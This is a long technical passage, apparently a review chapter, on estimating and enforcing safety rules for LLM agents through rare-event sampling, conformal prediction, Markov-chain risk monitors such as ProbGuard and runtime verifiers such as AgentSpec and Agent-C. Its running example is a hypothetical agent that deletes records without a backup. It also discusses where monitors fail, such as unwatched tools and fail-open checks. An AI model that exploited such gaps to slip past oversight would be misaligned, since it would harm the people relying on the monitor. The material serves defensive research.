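When violations are rare for ordinary reasons, the simplest improvement on waiting for them is to create the dangerous situation deliberately. Suppose the employer's logs show that the disk is full in 1% of real runs, and the agent then deletes the records anyway in 10% of those runs, so full disks cause a violation in 0.1% of all runs. A thousand ordinary test runs would contain about one such violation. If the test environment returns "disk full" every time, a thousand runs would contain about 100, and multiplying the observed violation rate by 1% gives a much more precise estimate of how often full disks cause violations in real runs.

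Multilevel splitting extends this to situations that the tester can't create directly. The program saves the state of each run that gets part of the way to a violation, for example to a failed backup, and starts several new runs from there. It estimates the probability of each stage and multiplies the estimates. Runs from the same saved state share their history, so they provide less information than the same number of independent runs. The uncertainty also grows with every stage. If two factors each have a 95% upper bound, the employer can be only 90% confident that both bounds hold, and therefore that the product of the bounds is an upper bound on the product of the factors.

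Importance sampling changes the agent's probabilities instead. Suppose the agent deletes the records immediately after the login with probability 0.001. The tester raises this to 0.1 during the test and gives each violation a weight of 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01. In 1,000 runs there will be about 100 violations with a total weight of about 1, so the estimate will be about 1/1,000, the true probability. Its standard error is about 9% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need roughly 110,000 runs for that precision.

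Importance sampling estimates how often the real agent violates a requirement from runs of a changed agent. It requires access to the token probabilities, because each run is weighted by the product, over all its tokens, of the token's probability under the real agent divided by its probability under the changed one. In long runs these weights can vary enormously, so that a few runs dominate the estimate. The estimate can also be too low, with no sign of this in the sample, if the changed agent rarely takes a path that the real agent sometimes takes to a violation.

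Another approach is to extrapolate from the sample. In 2025, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic measured how likely a model was to produce a harmful output for each of many queries, and how the highest probability grew with the number of queries. They used this trend to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of queries than they had tested. The forecast depends on the trend continuing, but the trend could break if some rare kind of request works in a completely different way.

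All of these methods work best when the tester already has an idea of what might go wrong. AISI similarly concluded from its GPT-6 Astra simulation that earlier incidents are a valuable guide to what to test, but that finding failures no earlier model has shown is still an open technical problem.

### Asking for help when the model is unsure

Besides judging the agent, a sample can be used with conformal prediction to decide when the agent should act and when it should ask a person. KnowNo (Ren et al., 2023) introduced this for robots that plan with a language model. The model proposes several possible next actions and gives each a probability, and the program then checks whether one stands out enough for the robot to act without asking.

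1. For each of n calibration tasks, a person marks the correct action. The task's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that action, so a high score means that the model did badly.
2. The developer chooses an error rate ε. The threshold q is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, in the list from lowest to highest.
3. In a new task, the prediction set contains every proposed action with a probability of at least 1 − q.
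4. If the set contains exactly one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

With 99 calibration tasks and ε = 10%, q is the 90th lowest score. If q is 0.80, an action needs a probability of at least 20% to enter the set. Suppose the database agent assigns 66.5% to "back up", 24.5% to "delete" and 9% to "report". The set then contains "back up" and "delete", so the agent asks. If the probabilities for another request are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, the set contains only "back up", and the agent backs up without asking.

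The guarantee, called coverage, is that the set contains the correct action with probability at least 1 − ε. It requires the new task to be exchangeable with the calibration tasks, meaning that every order of the 100 tasks is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but poor probabilities make the sets larger, so the agent asks more often.

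Coverage is an average over tasks, so the guarantee can hold even when errors are dangerously common among the actions that the agent takes without asking. Suppose the agent asks in 80% of tasks, and errors occur in the permitted 10% of tasks, all of them among the other 20%. Half of the actions that it takes without asking are then wrong. Small error rates also need many calibration tasks. For ε = 0.1%, the method needs at least 999. With fewer, the position in step 2 lies beyond the end of the list, so every action has to go into the set.

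KnowNo calibrates on whole runs because coverage at each step doesn't ensure coverage across a run. If ten steps each have 90% coverage and the errors are independent, all ten sets contain the correct action only 35% of the time. KnowNo scores each run by the highest score among its steps and sets the threshold from the ranking of those run scores. With probability at least 1 − ε, every set in a new run then contains the correct action. This threshold is stricter than one for single steps, so the agent asks more often.

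If a person always chooses the correct action when asked, the run also stays on a correct path with probability at least 1 − ε. If an employer sets ε to 10%, up to one run in ten may contain a wrong step, and the method does not ensure that this step is harmless. To limit deletions without a backup, the employer would have to count only those as errors and choose a far smaller ε.

In 2025, Davidov and colleagues applied the same idea to the number of times one can sample a model's response to a prompt before an unsafe one appears. Their method calculates a lower limit for each prompt, and the true number is at least that high for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. Unsafe responses are often too rare to appear in the limited number of samples tested, so the method draws on survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

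Bensalem and colleagues suggest estimating the safety of agents with this method, or with a form of conformal prediction that doesn't require exchangeable data. Barber and colleagues developed that form, which can give more weight to recent calibration tasks when the kinds of requests change over time. Its loss of coverage depends on how much the distribution has shifted, and an employer usually doesn't know the size of that shift. Bensalem and colleagues add that researchers have yet to extend any of these methods to agents with several layers of checks and runs of varying length.

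## Predicting violations from recorded runs

Counting violations in test runs gives one risk figure for a whole run, but doesn't show how the risk changes during the run, for example after the agent asks the user a question. A program can estimate a Markov chain of the agent's behaviour from the same recordings, then calculate the risk of a violation from whatever state the agent has reached.

### From runs to a Markov chain

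The estimate takes four steps:

1. A developer chooses predicates, so that each recorded state becomes a short list of yes-or-no answers.
2. The program counts nᵢⱼ, the number of times that state j followed state i, and nᵢ, the number of transitions out of state i.
3. It estimates the probability of going from i to j as nᵢⱼ / nᵢ.
4. A probabilistic model checker computes the probability of a violation from each state.

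Suppose the database agent has completed 100 runs. Between the login and the first backup or deletion, it made 200 decisions: 94 backups, 6 deletions and 100 questions to the user. The predicates are *logged-in*, *backed-up* and *deleted*, so a question leaves the state unchanged. The estimated probabilities are 47% for a backup, 3% for a deletion and 50% for a question. The violation probability x after the login therefore satisfies

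x = 0.03 + 0.50x

which gives 6%.

Six of the 100 runs broke the rule, and the chain's estimate of the risk at the start only reproduces that share. A chain built from plain frequencies always reproduces the observed share exactly, whichever predicates the developer chose, if every run starts in the same state and continues until it has either broken the rule or can no longer break it. The chain becomes useful later in the run, because it gives a separate risk for each state, such as the one after a failed backup.

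Plain frequencies assign a probability of zero to anything that never happened in the recordings. If an action occurs in 1% of runs, there is a 74% chance that 30 runs won't include it. Laplace smoothing avoids the zeros by adding a small number α, usually 1, to the count of every transition that the developer considers possible. If kᵢ transitions are possible from state i, the estimate becomes:

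(nᵢⱼ + α) / (nᵢ + kᵢα)

In the example, smoothing raises the violation probability from 6% to 6.9%. If 30 runs had contained 30 backups, 30 questions and no deletions, the smoothed chain would still give a risk of about 3%. That risk would come from the added counts, because no run would have shown the agent deleting anything too early.

### How ProbGuard uses the chain

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) turns this calculation into a warning system. Domain experts define which states are unsafe and which transitions are impossible. ProbGuard takes its predicates from the safety rule, learns a smoothed chain from recorded runs, and uses the model checker PRISM to compute the probability that the agent will stay safe starting from each state. During a run, it looks up the probability for the current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold θ.

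One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The predicates are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time is up. In the recordings, 31 of the 184 transitions from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to a state with the stove on, so the unsmoothed estimate of that probability is about 17%. If the robot plans to leave with the stove on and its probability of staying safe is 86%, a monitor with θ = 0.9 intervenes.

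ProbGuard can intervene by halting the run or by adding the rule, the current state and the predicted risk to the agent's prompt. The agent can ignore this warning. The chain stays fixed during deployment, so ProbGuard can calculate the risk for every state in advance. This reduces the delay per decision from 430 milliseconds to less than 50.

Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with a ReAct agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, gives the share of unsafe runs among those that ended in a violation or a completed task.

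| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Unsafe share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | 41% |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 37% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 34% |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 20% |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 20% |
| Re-prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 23% |

Halting at θ = 0.9 prevented most violations mainly by stopping most runs before they finished. Without a monitor, the violation and completion rates add up to 100%, so apparently no run had both outcomes. At θ = 0.9, the two rates add up to only 13%, and the other 87% of runs ended with neither outcome.

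Halting runs at random would also reduce violations but leave the unsafe share at 41%. Halting at θ = 0.3 or 0.5 does only slightly better. At the two stricter thresholds the share falls to 20%, which is evidence that the chain can be used to distinguish dangerous runs from safe ones. Re-prompting gives nearly the same share and keeps about 80% of the completed tasks, so it is the most useful setting in the table for an agent that responds to warnings. An employer might still prefer to halt if its agent can permanently delete records.

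### Early warnings and false alarms in driving

The other experiment used Apollo, a driving system made of neural networks and hand-written rules. Apollo does not use a language model, so the results show that the method works for another kind of system but do not show how well it predicts a language model's behaviour.

ProbGuard warned before the violation in all seven dangerous scenarios, which included collisions and failures to stop at a red light. Wang and Wei then measured how often it warned in safe runs.

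| Threshold θ | False alarms | Shortest average warning | Longest average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.01 seconds | 15.84 seconds |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.01 seconds | 23.02 seconds |
| 0.7 | 100% | 0.77 seconds | 38.66 seconds |

At θ = 0.7, a warning doesn't indicate whether a run is dangerous, because every safe run triggers one too. The result of 38.66 seconds is not evidence of good prediction, since an alarm that went off at the start of every run would also detect every violation, and earlier.

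Of the three thresholds, only 0.3 looks usable. But its shortest warning, 0.01 seconds, is too short to act on, since the monitor's calculation takes about 0.1 seconds. The safe runs also came from just six scenarios. If each scenario counts as one observation, six scenarios without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 39%.

### How many runs the guarantee needs

ProbGuard's algorithm comes with a bound on estimation error, known as a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. If p is the true probability of staying safe and p̂ is the learned chain's answer, the guarantee is:

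P(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the answer is within ten percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. To earn this guarantee for a smoothed chain with |S| states, the runs must visit each state i often enough:

nᵢ ≥ (1.1B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2|S|/δ) · [1/4 − (maxⱼ |1/2 − nᵢⱼ/nᵢ| − 2ε/3)²]

The formula comes from Bazille and colleagues (2020). B measures how much small errors in the transition probabilities can change the final risk, and the required number of visits grows with the square of B.

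In the driving chains, B was between 10 million and 100 million because a car rarely changes its abstract state. Suppose that at each time step a car has a 0.01% chance of crashing, a 0.09% chance of safely leaving the situation and a 99.9% chance of staying in it. Its chance of crashing before it safely leaves is 10%. Raising the crash probability to 0.02% per step raises that chance to 18%. Because B was so large, Wang and Wei used plain frequencies for these chains and accepted a weaker guarantee that covers only the property being checked.

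| | Runs required | Runs used |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, plain frequencies | 185 to 1,016 | 30 per scenario |
| Household tasks, smoothed | 530 to about 100,000 | 30 per task |

The lower figure for driving, 185, is the number of runs Hoeffding's inequality requires to estimate one probability to within ten points. With 30 runs, the same inequality only limits the error to about 25 points. The upper figure for household tasks may be too low, because B reached 481 there. With that value, the formula requires more than 12 million visits to each state, or over 120 visits per run with 100,000 runs.

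Wang and Wei acknowledge that 30 runs cannot certify anything, but they wanted to test whether a small sample can still produce useful warnings. The household results suggest that it can. However, the agent ran at temperature zero, so repeated runs of the same task may have been very similar and revealed fewer of its possible mistakes than 30 varied runs would have.

Even a certified chain would need a tighter guarantee for a monitor with a high threshold. If the chain gives a 94% probability of staying safe and ε is 0.1, the true probability could be as low as 84%, but a monitor with θ = 0.9 would not intervene.

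### When the risk depends on the history

The 200 decisions of the database agent look different when the developer separates them by whether the agent has already asked a question.

| Situation | Back up | Delete | Ask the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question yet | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| At least one question | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Both together | 94 | 6 | 100 |

After a question, the probability of deleting without a backup at the next decision rises from 1% to 5%. Let y be the violation probability after a question and x the violation probability at the start:

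y = 0.05 + 0.50y, so y = 10%

x = 0.01 + 0.50y = 6%

The chain with the three predicates merges the two situations and gives a 6% probability of a violation in both. Suppose the employer wants the monitor to intervene whenever the probability of staying safe falls below 92%. After the first question, the true probability of staying safe is 90%, but the chain gives 94%, so the monitor fails to intervene.

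More runs would make the merged chain's estimate of 6% more precise but would not correct the error. Comparing the chain's prediction for the whole run with the observed share of violations wouldn't reveal the error either, because both are 6%.

The merged chain can also mislead a developer who uses it to evaluate a change. Suppose the developer removes the agent's option to ask questions, and the agent still chooses between backups and deletions in the same proportions. The merged chain predicts no improvement, since 3 / (3 + 47) is still 6%. But the agent would never reach the more dangerous situation, so the risk would fall to 2%.

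ProbGuard could easily make this mistake because it takes its predicates from the safety rule, and the backup rule doesn't mention questions. Wang and Wei name the Markov assumption as a main threat to their results. They also point out that the PAC guarantee covers errors from limited data but not from an inadequate choice of states.

In this example, adding the predicate "has asked a question" fixes the problem, and the chain then gives 6% at the start and 10% afterwards. But a developer has to know which detail of the history matters, and each new predicate leaves fewer observations per state. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to help choose the abstract states before it learns a probabilistic automaton from an agent's runs. The language model could suggest predicates that a developer would overlook, but somebody still has to test whether the resulting states contain enough of the history.

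### Testing whether a chain fits

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* presents TraceToChain, a program that builds a Markov chain from recorded runs, each of which ends in success or failure. It automatically groups similar steps into states, counts the transitions between states and smooths the counts. It then runs two tests on the chain and accepts it for use only if it passes both.

One test compares how many steps successful runs took with how many the chain predicts. The other compares the chain with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the current state and the one before it. A second-order chain always fits at least as well, so the test uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters:

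Δ = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁)

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-probabilities that the two chains assign to the recorded runs, and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of free parameters. If Δ is negative, the extra memory improves the fit enough to justify its added parameters, and TraceToChain rejects the simpler chain.

The comparison with a second-order chain is essential. In a simulation with 15 sets of runs that depended on the previous state as well as the current one, the test of run lengths rejected none of the simple chains, while the AIC test rejected all 15. On 30 sets of 300 runs from a true Markov chain, TraceToChain accepted every chain.

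Given enough runs, the AIC test could detect the database agent's changed behaviour, because the agent was still logged out in the state before its first decision but not in the state before its later ones. Thirty runs contain fewer than two early deletions on average, which is too few to reveal a pattern. In 300 runs there would be about 18, with about three at the first decision and 15 after a question. Even with many runs, the test might miss a dependence on something that happened ten steps earlier, since the second-order chain includes only one more past state than the first-order chain.

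The same paper derives a check for hidden differences between repeated runs. For independent attempts with success rate R, pass^k is Rᵏ. If the attempts share a hidden condition, pass^k is at least as high and usually higher. For example, suppose an agent succeeds in every attempt when a server is working well and in 44% of attempts when it is overloaded, and each condition holds half the time. The average success rate is 72%, as for the refund agent, but if the server's condition stays the same for all five attempts, pass^5 is 51% instead of 19%. A large gap between the observed pass^k and Rᵏ therefore suggests that no single chain describes all the attempts.

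TraceToChain also predicted how success rates grew with the number of steps in held-out runs. Across seven simulated agent frameworks, each with 200 runs for fitting and 200 for testing, the largest error was 5.3 percentage points. But a Markov chain with some noise added had generated all of those runs, so the result confirms only that TraceToChain can recover a chain when one exists. The paper leaves tests on real agents' runs to future work.

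### Learning while the agent works

ProbGuard's chain describes the agent as it was when the developers recorded its runs, so an update to the language model can make the chain out of date. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) instead proposes learning a Markov decision process while the agent operates. It translates the agent's observed inputs and outputs into transitions between states, uses these to build and update the process, and runs a probabilistic model checker on it in real time. A Markov decision process separates the agent's actions from their outcomes, so a developer could see whether the risk has risen because the agent deletes records earlier or because the backup tool fails more often.

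A model learned online starts with few observations, and it can learn from an irreversible deletion only after the deletion has happened. Old observations can also make a change in the agent's behavior hard to detect. Suppose an agent broke the rule in 10 of its first 1,000 runs, and then an update raises its violation probability to 20%. After 50 more runs, the record contains about 20 violations in 1,050 runs, so a program that weighted all runs equally would estimate the risk at 1.9%. Giving recent runs more weight would make the estimate adjust faster but also fluctuate more, because it would depend on fewer runs.

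*Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of ways to validate agents, places AgentGuard among the systems that monitor and contain a single agent's execution. According to the review, most work on monitoring doesn't connect such safeguards with the requirements, simulations and audit records that an organisation would need to justify a deployment.

### Combining the risks of several steps

Sometimes a developer knows how often each step or component fails but has no chain for the whole agent. The chain rule of probability gives the exact way to combine such figures:

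P(all steps safe) = P(step 1 safe) × P(step 2 safe, given that step 1 was) × …

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each of which is safe in 99% of runs. Multiplying the steps' separate success rates to estimate how often the whole run is safe assumes that failures at different steps are independent.

| Failures at different steps | Runs in which all 20 steps are safe |
|---|---|
| always occur in the same runs | 99% |
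| are independent | 81.8% |
| never occur in the same run | 80% |

The last row gives the union bound. The probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, however the failures depend on one another. When one failure is enough to break the rule and the separate rates are accurate, assuming independence can understate the risk by a factor of at most about 1.6.

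The independence assumption is much more dangerous when several safeguards have to fail together, as with two validators that share a domain model. If an agent makes two backups and each is unusable in 1% of runs, independence implies that both are unusable in 0.01% of runs. But if the backups are on the same disk, both could be unusable in 1% of runs, a hundred times as many.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates upper bounds on the probability of a violation that hold however the underlying events depend on each other. In one example, an agent is about to send an outside service text based on two earlier messages. A classifier gives a 45% probability that the first message contains sensitive company information and a 25% probability that the second does. A program that compares each figure separately with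 a limit of 50% allows the call. But the probability that at least one message is sensitive would be 59% if the two events were independent, and could be as high as 70% if they were not. It could also be as low as 45%, in which case blocking the call would be unnecessarily strict.

For longer runs, computing the exact worst case requires a variable for every combination of uncertain facts, so 30 facts would need more than a billion variables. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead solve a smaller optimisation problem that tracks only the probabilities of single facts and of pairs. Its answer is never below the true worst case, so if the input probabilities are right, any action whose bound is under the limit meets the limit. However, the program may block some acceptable actions. The researchers also assume that an attacker can't make the classifier or another tool fail more often, and they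 leave testing that assumption to others.

### Contracts between layers

Bensalem and colleagues propose organising an agent's safeguards into three layers, each with a probabilistic contract. A contract consists of an assumption and a guarantee that holds with a stated probability when the assumption is met. Each layer's guarantee provides the next layer's assumption.

In Bensalem and colleagues' example, a robot in a care home has to visit three residents. The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's request and the home's rules. The operational layer checks the current surroundings and might block a visit because a clinical procedure is taking place in the room. The functional layer controls speed and force while the robot moves. The success rates given for the layers, 95%, 90% and 92%, are illustrative and based loosely on results for other systems.

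| Information used | Calculation | Probability that all three guarantees hold |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rates only | 1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08) | at least 77.0% |
| Separate rates and independence | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 | 78.7% |
| Each pair fails together in 2% of runs | 0.770 + 3 × 0.02 | 83.0% |
| All three also fail together in 0.4% | 0.830 − 0.004 | 82.6% |
| Success rates given that earlier layers succeeded | 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 | 85.7% |

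The 83.0% figure is an upper bound, although the paper presents it as a lower bound. The exact value, given in the next row, is 82.6%. Adding the three failure rates counts a run with two failures twice. Adding back the overlaps corrects this, but overcorrects for runs in which all three layers fail. Such runs make up at most 2% of the total, so the overlaps imply a probability between 81% and 83%.

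The last two rows are also inconsistent with each other, although both formulas are exact. If the first two layers fail together in 2% of runs, the second succeeds in 91.6% of the runs in which the first succeeds, not 94%. The chain rule still holds, but a developer who combines estimates from different tests could make the same mistake without noticing.

The system's success rate cannot exceed that of its weakest layer. If the operational layer's success rate falls to 75%, the lower bound on the system's rate, calculated from the separate rates, falls to 62%. Improving the other two layers to 99% each raises that bound only to 73%, and the system's rate still cannot exceed 75%.

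Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three layers are needed because some of the necessary information arrives before the robot observes anything, some after it has observed its surroundings, and some while it moves. One program could receive it all as it arrives, but they would count that program as three layers with hidden boundaries. Their argument therefore supports checking at all three times more strongly than it supports building three separate components.

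Their main caveat is that a single language model may work in several layers, so one misunderstanding can make all of them fail together. They warn that more shared failures make the 83.0% figure look better while the true risk increases. But if each layer's failure rate is fixed, more overlap raises the probability that all three guarantees hold, because the failures fall in fewer runs. Their warning does apply when one layer is supposed to catch another's mistakes. For example, if the layer that checks the plan and a later layer both overlook a missing backup for the same reason, the deletion goes ahead.

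One proposal for reducing shared failures is to base the functional layer on a separate model of the robot's movements. Using different language models in the other layers would help less, because those models learned from much of the same data and would examine the same plan. Anyone using the system would have to measure how often the models overlook the same mistake.

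## Checking a run while it happens

An employer who can't estimate the risk of a deletion without a backup can still prevent one by having a program check each action before the agent carries it out. Researchers call the program a runtime monitor and the method runtime verification. The monitor compares the actions and results of a run with a formal rule as they occur. It can store earlier actions, so it can detect violations that can't be detected from any single action. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies the method to recorded attacks, including STAC, a set of 483 attacks that chain together individually harmless-looking tool calls.

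### Three verdicts on an unfinished run

A finished run either keeps a rule or breaks it. While the run is still going on, the answer may depend on what happens next. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart therefore defined three verdicts for formulas in temporal logic:

- satisfied, if the formula is true for every possible continuation of the run,
- violated, if it is false for every possible continuation,
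- undecided, if it is true for some continuations and false for others.

The possible continuations include every sequence of states, however unlikely the agent is to produce it. The table gives the verdicts for a run in which the first backup fails.

| Action and result | No deletion before a backup | A report is eventually sent |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | undecided | undecided |
| log in | undecided | undecided |
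| back up, "disk full" | undecided | undecided |
| back up, "success" | satisfied | undecided |
| delete | satisfied | undecided |
| report | satisfied | satisfied |

If the agent had deleted the records straight after "disk full", the first verdict would have changed to violated. A monitor for the backup rule only needs to store the current verdict. While the rule is undecided, a successful backup makes it satisfied, a deletion makes it violated, and anything else leaves it undecided. Once the rule is satisfied or violated, later events don't change the verdict.

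The shorter formula given at the start, G(deleted ⇒ backed-up), needs a monitor that keeps running after the deletion, because the agent could still lose the backup.

The rule about the report can never be violated during a run, because the agent could always send the report later. A monitor can neither confirm nor refute "Every deletion is eventually followed by a report", because the agent might delete something else without reporting it, and a missing report might still arrive. If the report has to follow within five actions of the deletion, the monitor can detect a violation after the fifth.

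### What stopping a run can enforce

In 2000, Fred Schneider showed that a monitor whose only power is to stop a run can enforce only safety rules. When the monitor stops the run, whatever has happened so far becomes the whole run. The monitor can therefore enforce the backup rule by stopping the database agent just before a forbidden deletion. It can't enforce a rule that the agent must eventually deliver a report, because an agent that has been stopped will never deliver one.

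A monitor can't enforce some safety rules by stopping the agent. In ProbGuard's example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If a monitor stops the robot in the living room after nine minutes, the robot will still be out of the kitchen when the limit passes. The monitor has to intervene while the robot still has time to go back.

A monitor that can take actions could, for example, send a report when the agent tries to finish without one, though this would still fail if the mail server were down.

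A monitor that checks the backup rule by reading the database log can give a correct verdict of "violated" after the records are already gone. To protect the records, the program has to hold each proposed tool call and compute the verdict for the run so far with that call added. If the verdict is "violated", the program doesn't pass the call to the tool.

### Why sampling does not weaken the check

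A monitor's verdict depends only on the rule, the run so far and the proposed action. As with a plan validator, how the language model arrived at the proposal doesn't matter. If the agent proposes a deletion without a backup in a quarter of its runs, a monitor that checks every proposal blocks the deletion in all of those runs.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, prove that if a run has complied with the rules so far and their system, Agent-C, approves the next tool call, the run still complies after that call. The proof doesn't use the language model's probabilities.

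Sampling again is a poor substitute for checking a run while it happens. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. It succeeded in 29.6% of attempts, but the probability of succeeding in all five attempts at the same task was 8.0%, even though the agent and the simulated customer both ran at temperature zero. In 78% of the failures, the database was wrong but no tool had returned an error, so an airline that saw only the tools' replies wouldn't know to repeat those runs.

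### What the monitor relies on

The guarantee holds only if the monitor sees every relevant action. A monitor that watches only the delete tool misses a DELETE command sent through *run command*. The monitor also needs an accurate record of earlier actions and of where their data came from, which *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* treats as a prerequisite for any rule that depends on history. Finally, the monitor itself has to work. Reddy and colleagues programmed their checks to let a call through if the check crashed, which avoids needless blocks, but an employer with irreplaceable records would want a crashed check to block the call.

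The rule also has to be right. Reddy and colleagues used four checks, called gates. One fired 161 times and was right every time, while another had a precision of 5%, so about 19 of every 20 blocks were mistakes. Both gates were deterministic programs, so the second would repeat its mistakes in the same situations.

Finally, the agent needs a safe way to continue after the monitor blocks an action. He et al. point out that blocking an action can leave the agent stranded, especially if its earlier actions can't be undone. Suppose the database agent takes the company's website offline before making the backup. If the backup fails and the monitor stops the run, the records are safe but the website stays down, which no rule about deletions would have prevented.

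### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing rules that a program enforces during a run. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. The backup rule could look like this:

```
rule @backup_first
trigger delete
check !backup_succeeded
enforce stop
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here a proposed call to the delete tool. The condition describes the dangerous case, and the exclamation mark means "not". *backup_succeeded* is a short program that the employer has to write, which looks for a successful backup in the run so far. If the condition is true, AgentSpec can do one of four things:

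- stop the run,
- ask the user whether to proceed,
- carry out an action that the developer chose in advance,
- tell the language model which rule it was about to break and ask for a different action.

Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec into LangChain, a toolkit for agents. AgentSpec checks the rules before each action, after each observation and when the agent tries to finish. According to the paper, these checks add only milliseconds.

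They tested it in three settings. In the first, an agent received 750 requests to run risky code, 30 in each of 25 categories. It tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79%. The paper reports over 90%, which would match the result without two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the requested fault (333 of 364, or 91%). The rules did worst on side-channel vulnerabilities, flagging three of 25 attempts. People then reviewed the flagged programs and judged about a sixth of them harmless.

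In the second setting, a household robot received dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. It carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a category without AgentSpec, and none in any of the ten categories with it. The share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

The third setting was driving, where stopping isn't always safe. In one of the eight scenarios, a car broke the law by stopping in the fast lane. The rules therefore adjusted how the car drove, for example by increasing its distance from the vehicle in front, and the car obeyed the law in every run.

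Wang and colleagues wrote the rules for code from descriptions of the same risks they tested them on, so the results are better evidence of what the language can express than of how well the rules handle new risks. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from examples, then tested those rules on other cases. Its rules for the robot were right in 96% of the cases they flagged but missed 29% of all dangerous cases.

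### Agent-C

Agent-C is built for rules about the order of actions. The main form is *Before*, which requires one call to come before another. The backup rule would be:

```
Before(delete(table = t1), True,
       b: backup(table = t2),
       t1 == t2 && output(b) == "success")
```

This rule allows a deletion only if an earlier backup of the same table returned "success". "True" means that the rule applies to every deletion, whatever its arguments. A rule can also refer to the current state of the tools, such as the payment method recorded for an order. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes that state, because otherwise a call could pass the check and still break the rule when it runs.

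Agent-C checks a tool call as follows:

1. The language model generates the name of a tool and its arguments.
2. Agent-C looks up any information about the tools' state that the rules mention.
3. It translates the rules, the run so far and the proposed call into one logical formula.
4. Z3, a program that tests whether a formula can be true, looks for a continuation of the run that would satisfy the rules.
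5. If Z3 finds that one exists, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.
6. If every attempt fails, Agent-C adds an error message to the agent's context, and the run continues from there.

Agent-C allows a call unless the resulting verdict would be "violated". If Z3 can't reach an answer, Agent-C rejects the call, which is the safe choice. The continuation in step 4 only has to be logically possible. Agent-C doesn't check that the agent could find it or that the tools would work.

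The form *After* requires a later call, such as a report after every deletion. Stopping a run can't enforce this kind of rule. If the agent tries to finish without the report, Agent-C can only end the run in an error state, and the theorem about complete runs doesn't cover such runs.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. Their main measure is the share of tasks that the agent completes without breaking a rule. They call it utility, but Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, call it the safe success rate (SSR) and define it for n runs as:

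SSR = (1/n) · Σᵢ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is 1 if run i achieves the goal and 0 otherwise, and Vᵢ is 1 if the run breaks at least one rule and 0 otherwise. Only a run that achieves the goal and keeps every rule counts.

| Model and tasks | Runs without a violation, no monitor | Safe success, no monitor | Safe success, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
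| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

No run with Agent-C broke a rule, which follows from the design because the test used the same policies that Agent-C enforced. The increase in safe success is more informative. It was large for Qwen and small for the stronger models, which had less room to improve in retail. Agent-C also stopped attacks by simulated malicious customers. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful task in 29% of the retail attacks. Agent-C slowed Qwen from 333 to 480 seconds per ordinary task.

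Kamath and colleagues also tested AgentSpec with the same policies. With Qwen3-32B, 84% of retail runs and 79% of airline runs kept every rule. Sampling can't explain the violations in the other runs, because complete rules checked before every call would have blocked them. Either AgentSpec's language couldn't express some of the policies or the rules written in it had gaps. For policies about order, gaps seem at least as likely as a limit of the language, because AgentSpec's conditions can be arbitrary programs that read the whole run so far.

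The way Agent-C replaces a blocked call can also affect safe success. If it has access to the model's token probabilities, it can return to the start of the tool call and generate a different one. Otherwise it has to send the whole prompt again. With the small Qwen3-8B model, both versions prevented every violation, but safe success in retail was 42.1% with access to token probabilities and 36.5% without it.

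### The verifier tax

Sah and colleagues got a much less favourable result on τ-bench, testing two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 runs. The basic agent called tools directly. In the safety version, the same language model also planned each step and checked each proposed action against the written policy. If it rejected an action, the agent received the reason and tried again. After three rejections in a row, the program carried out the last proposal anyway.

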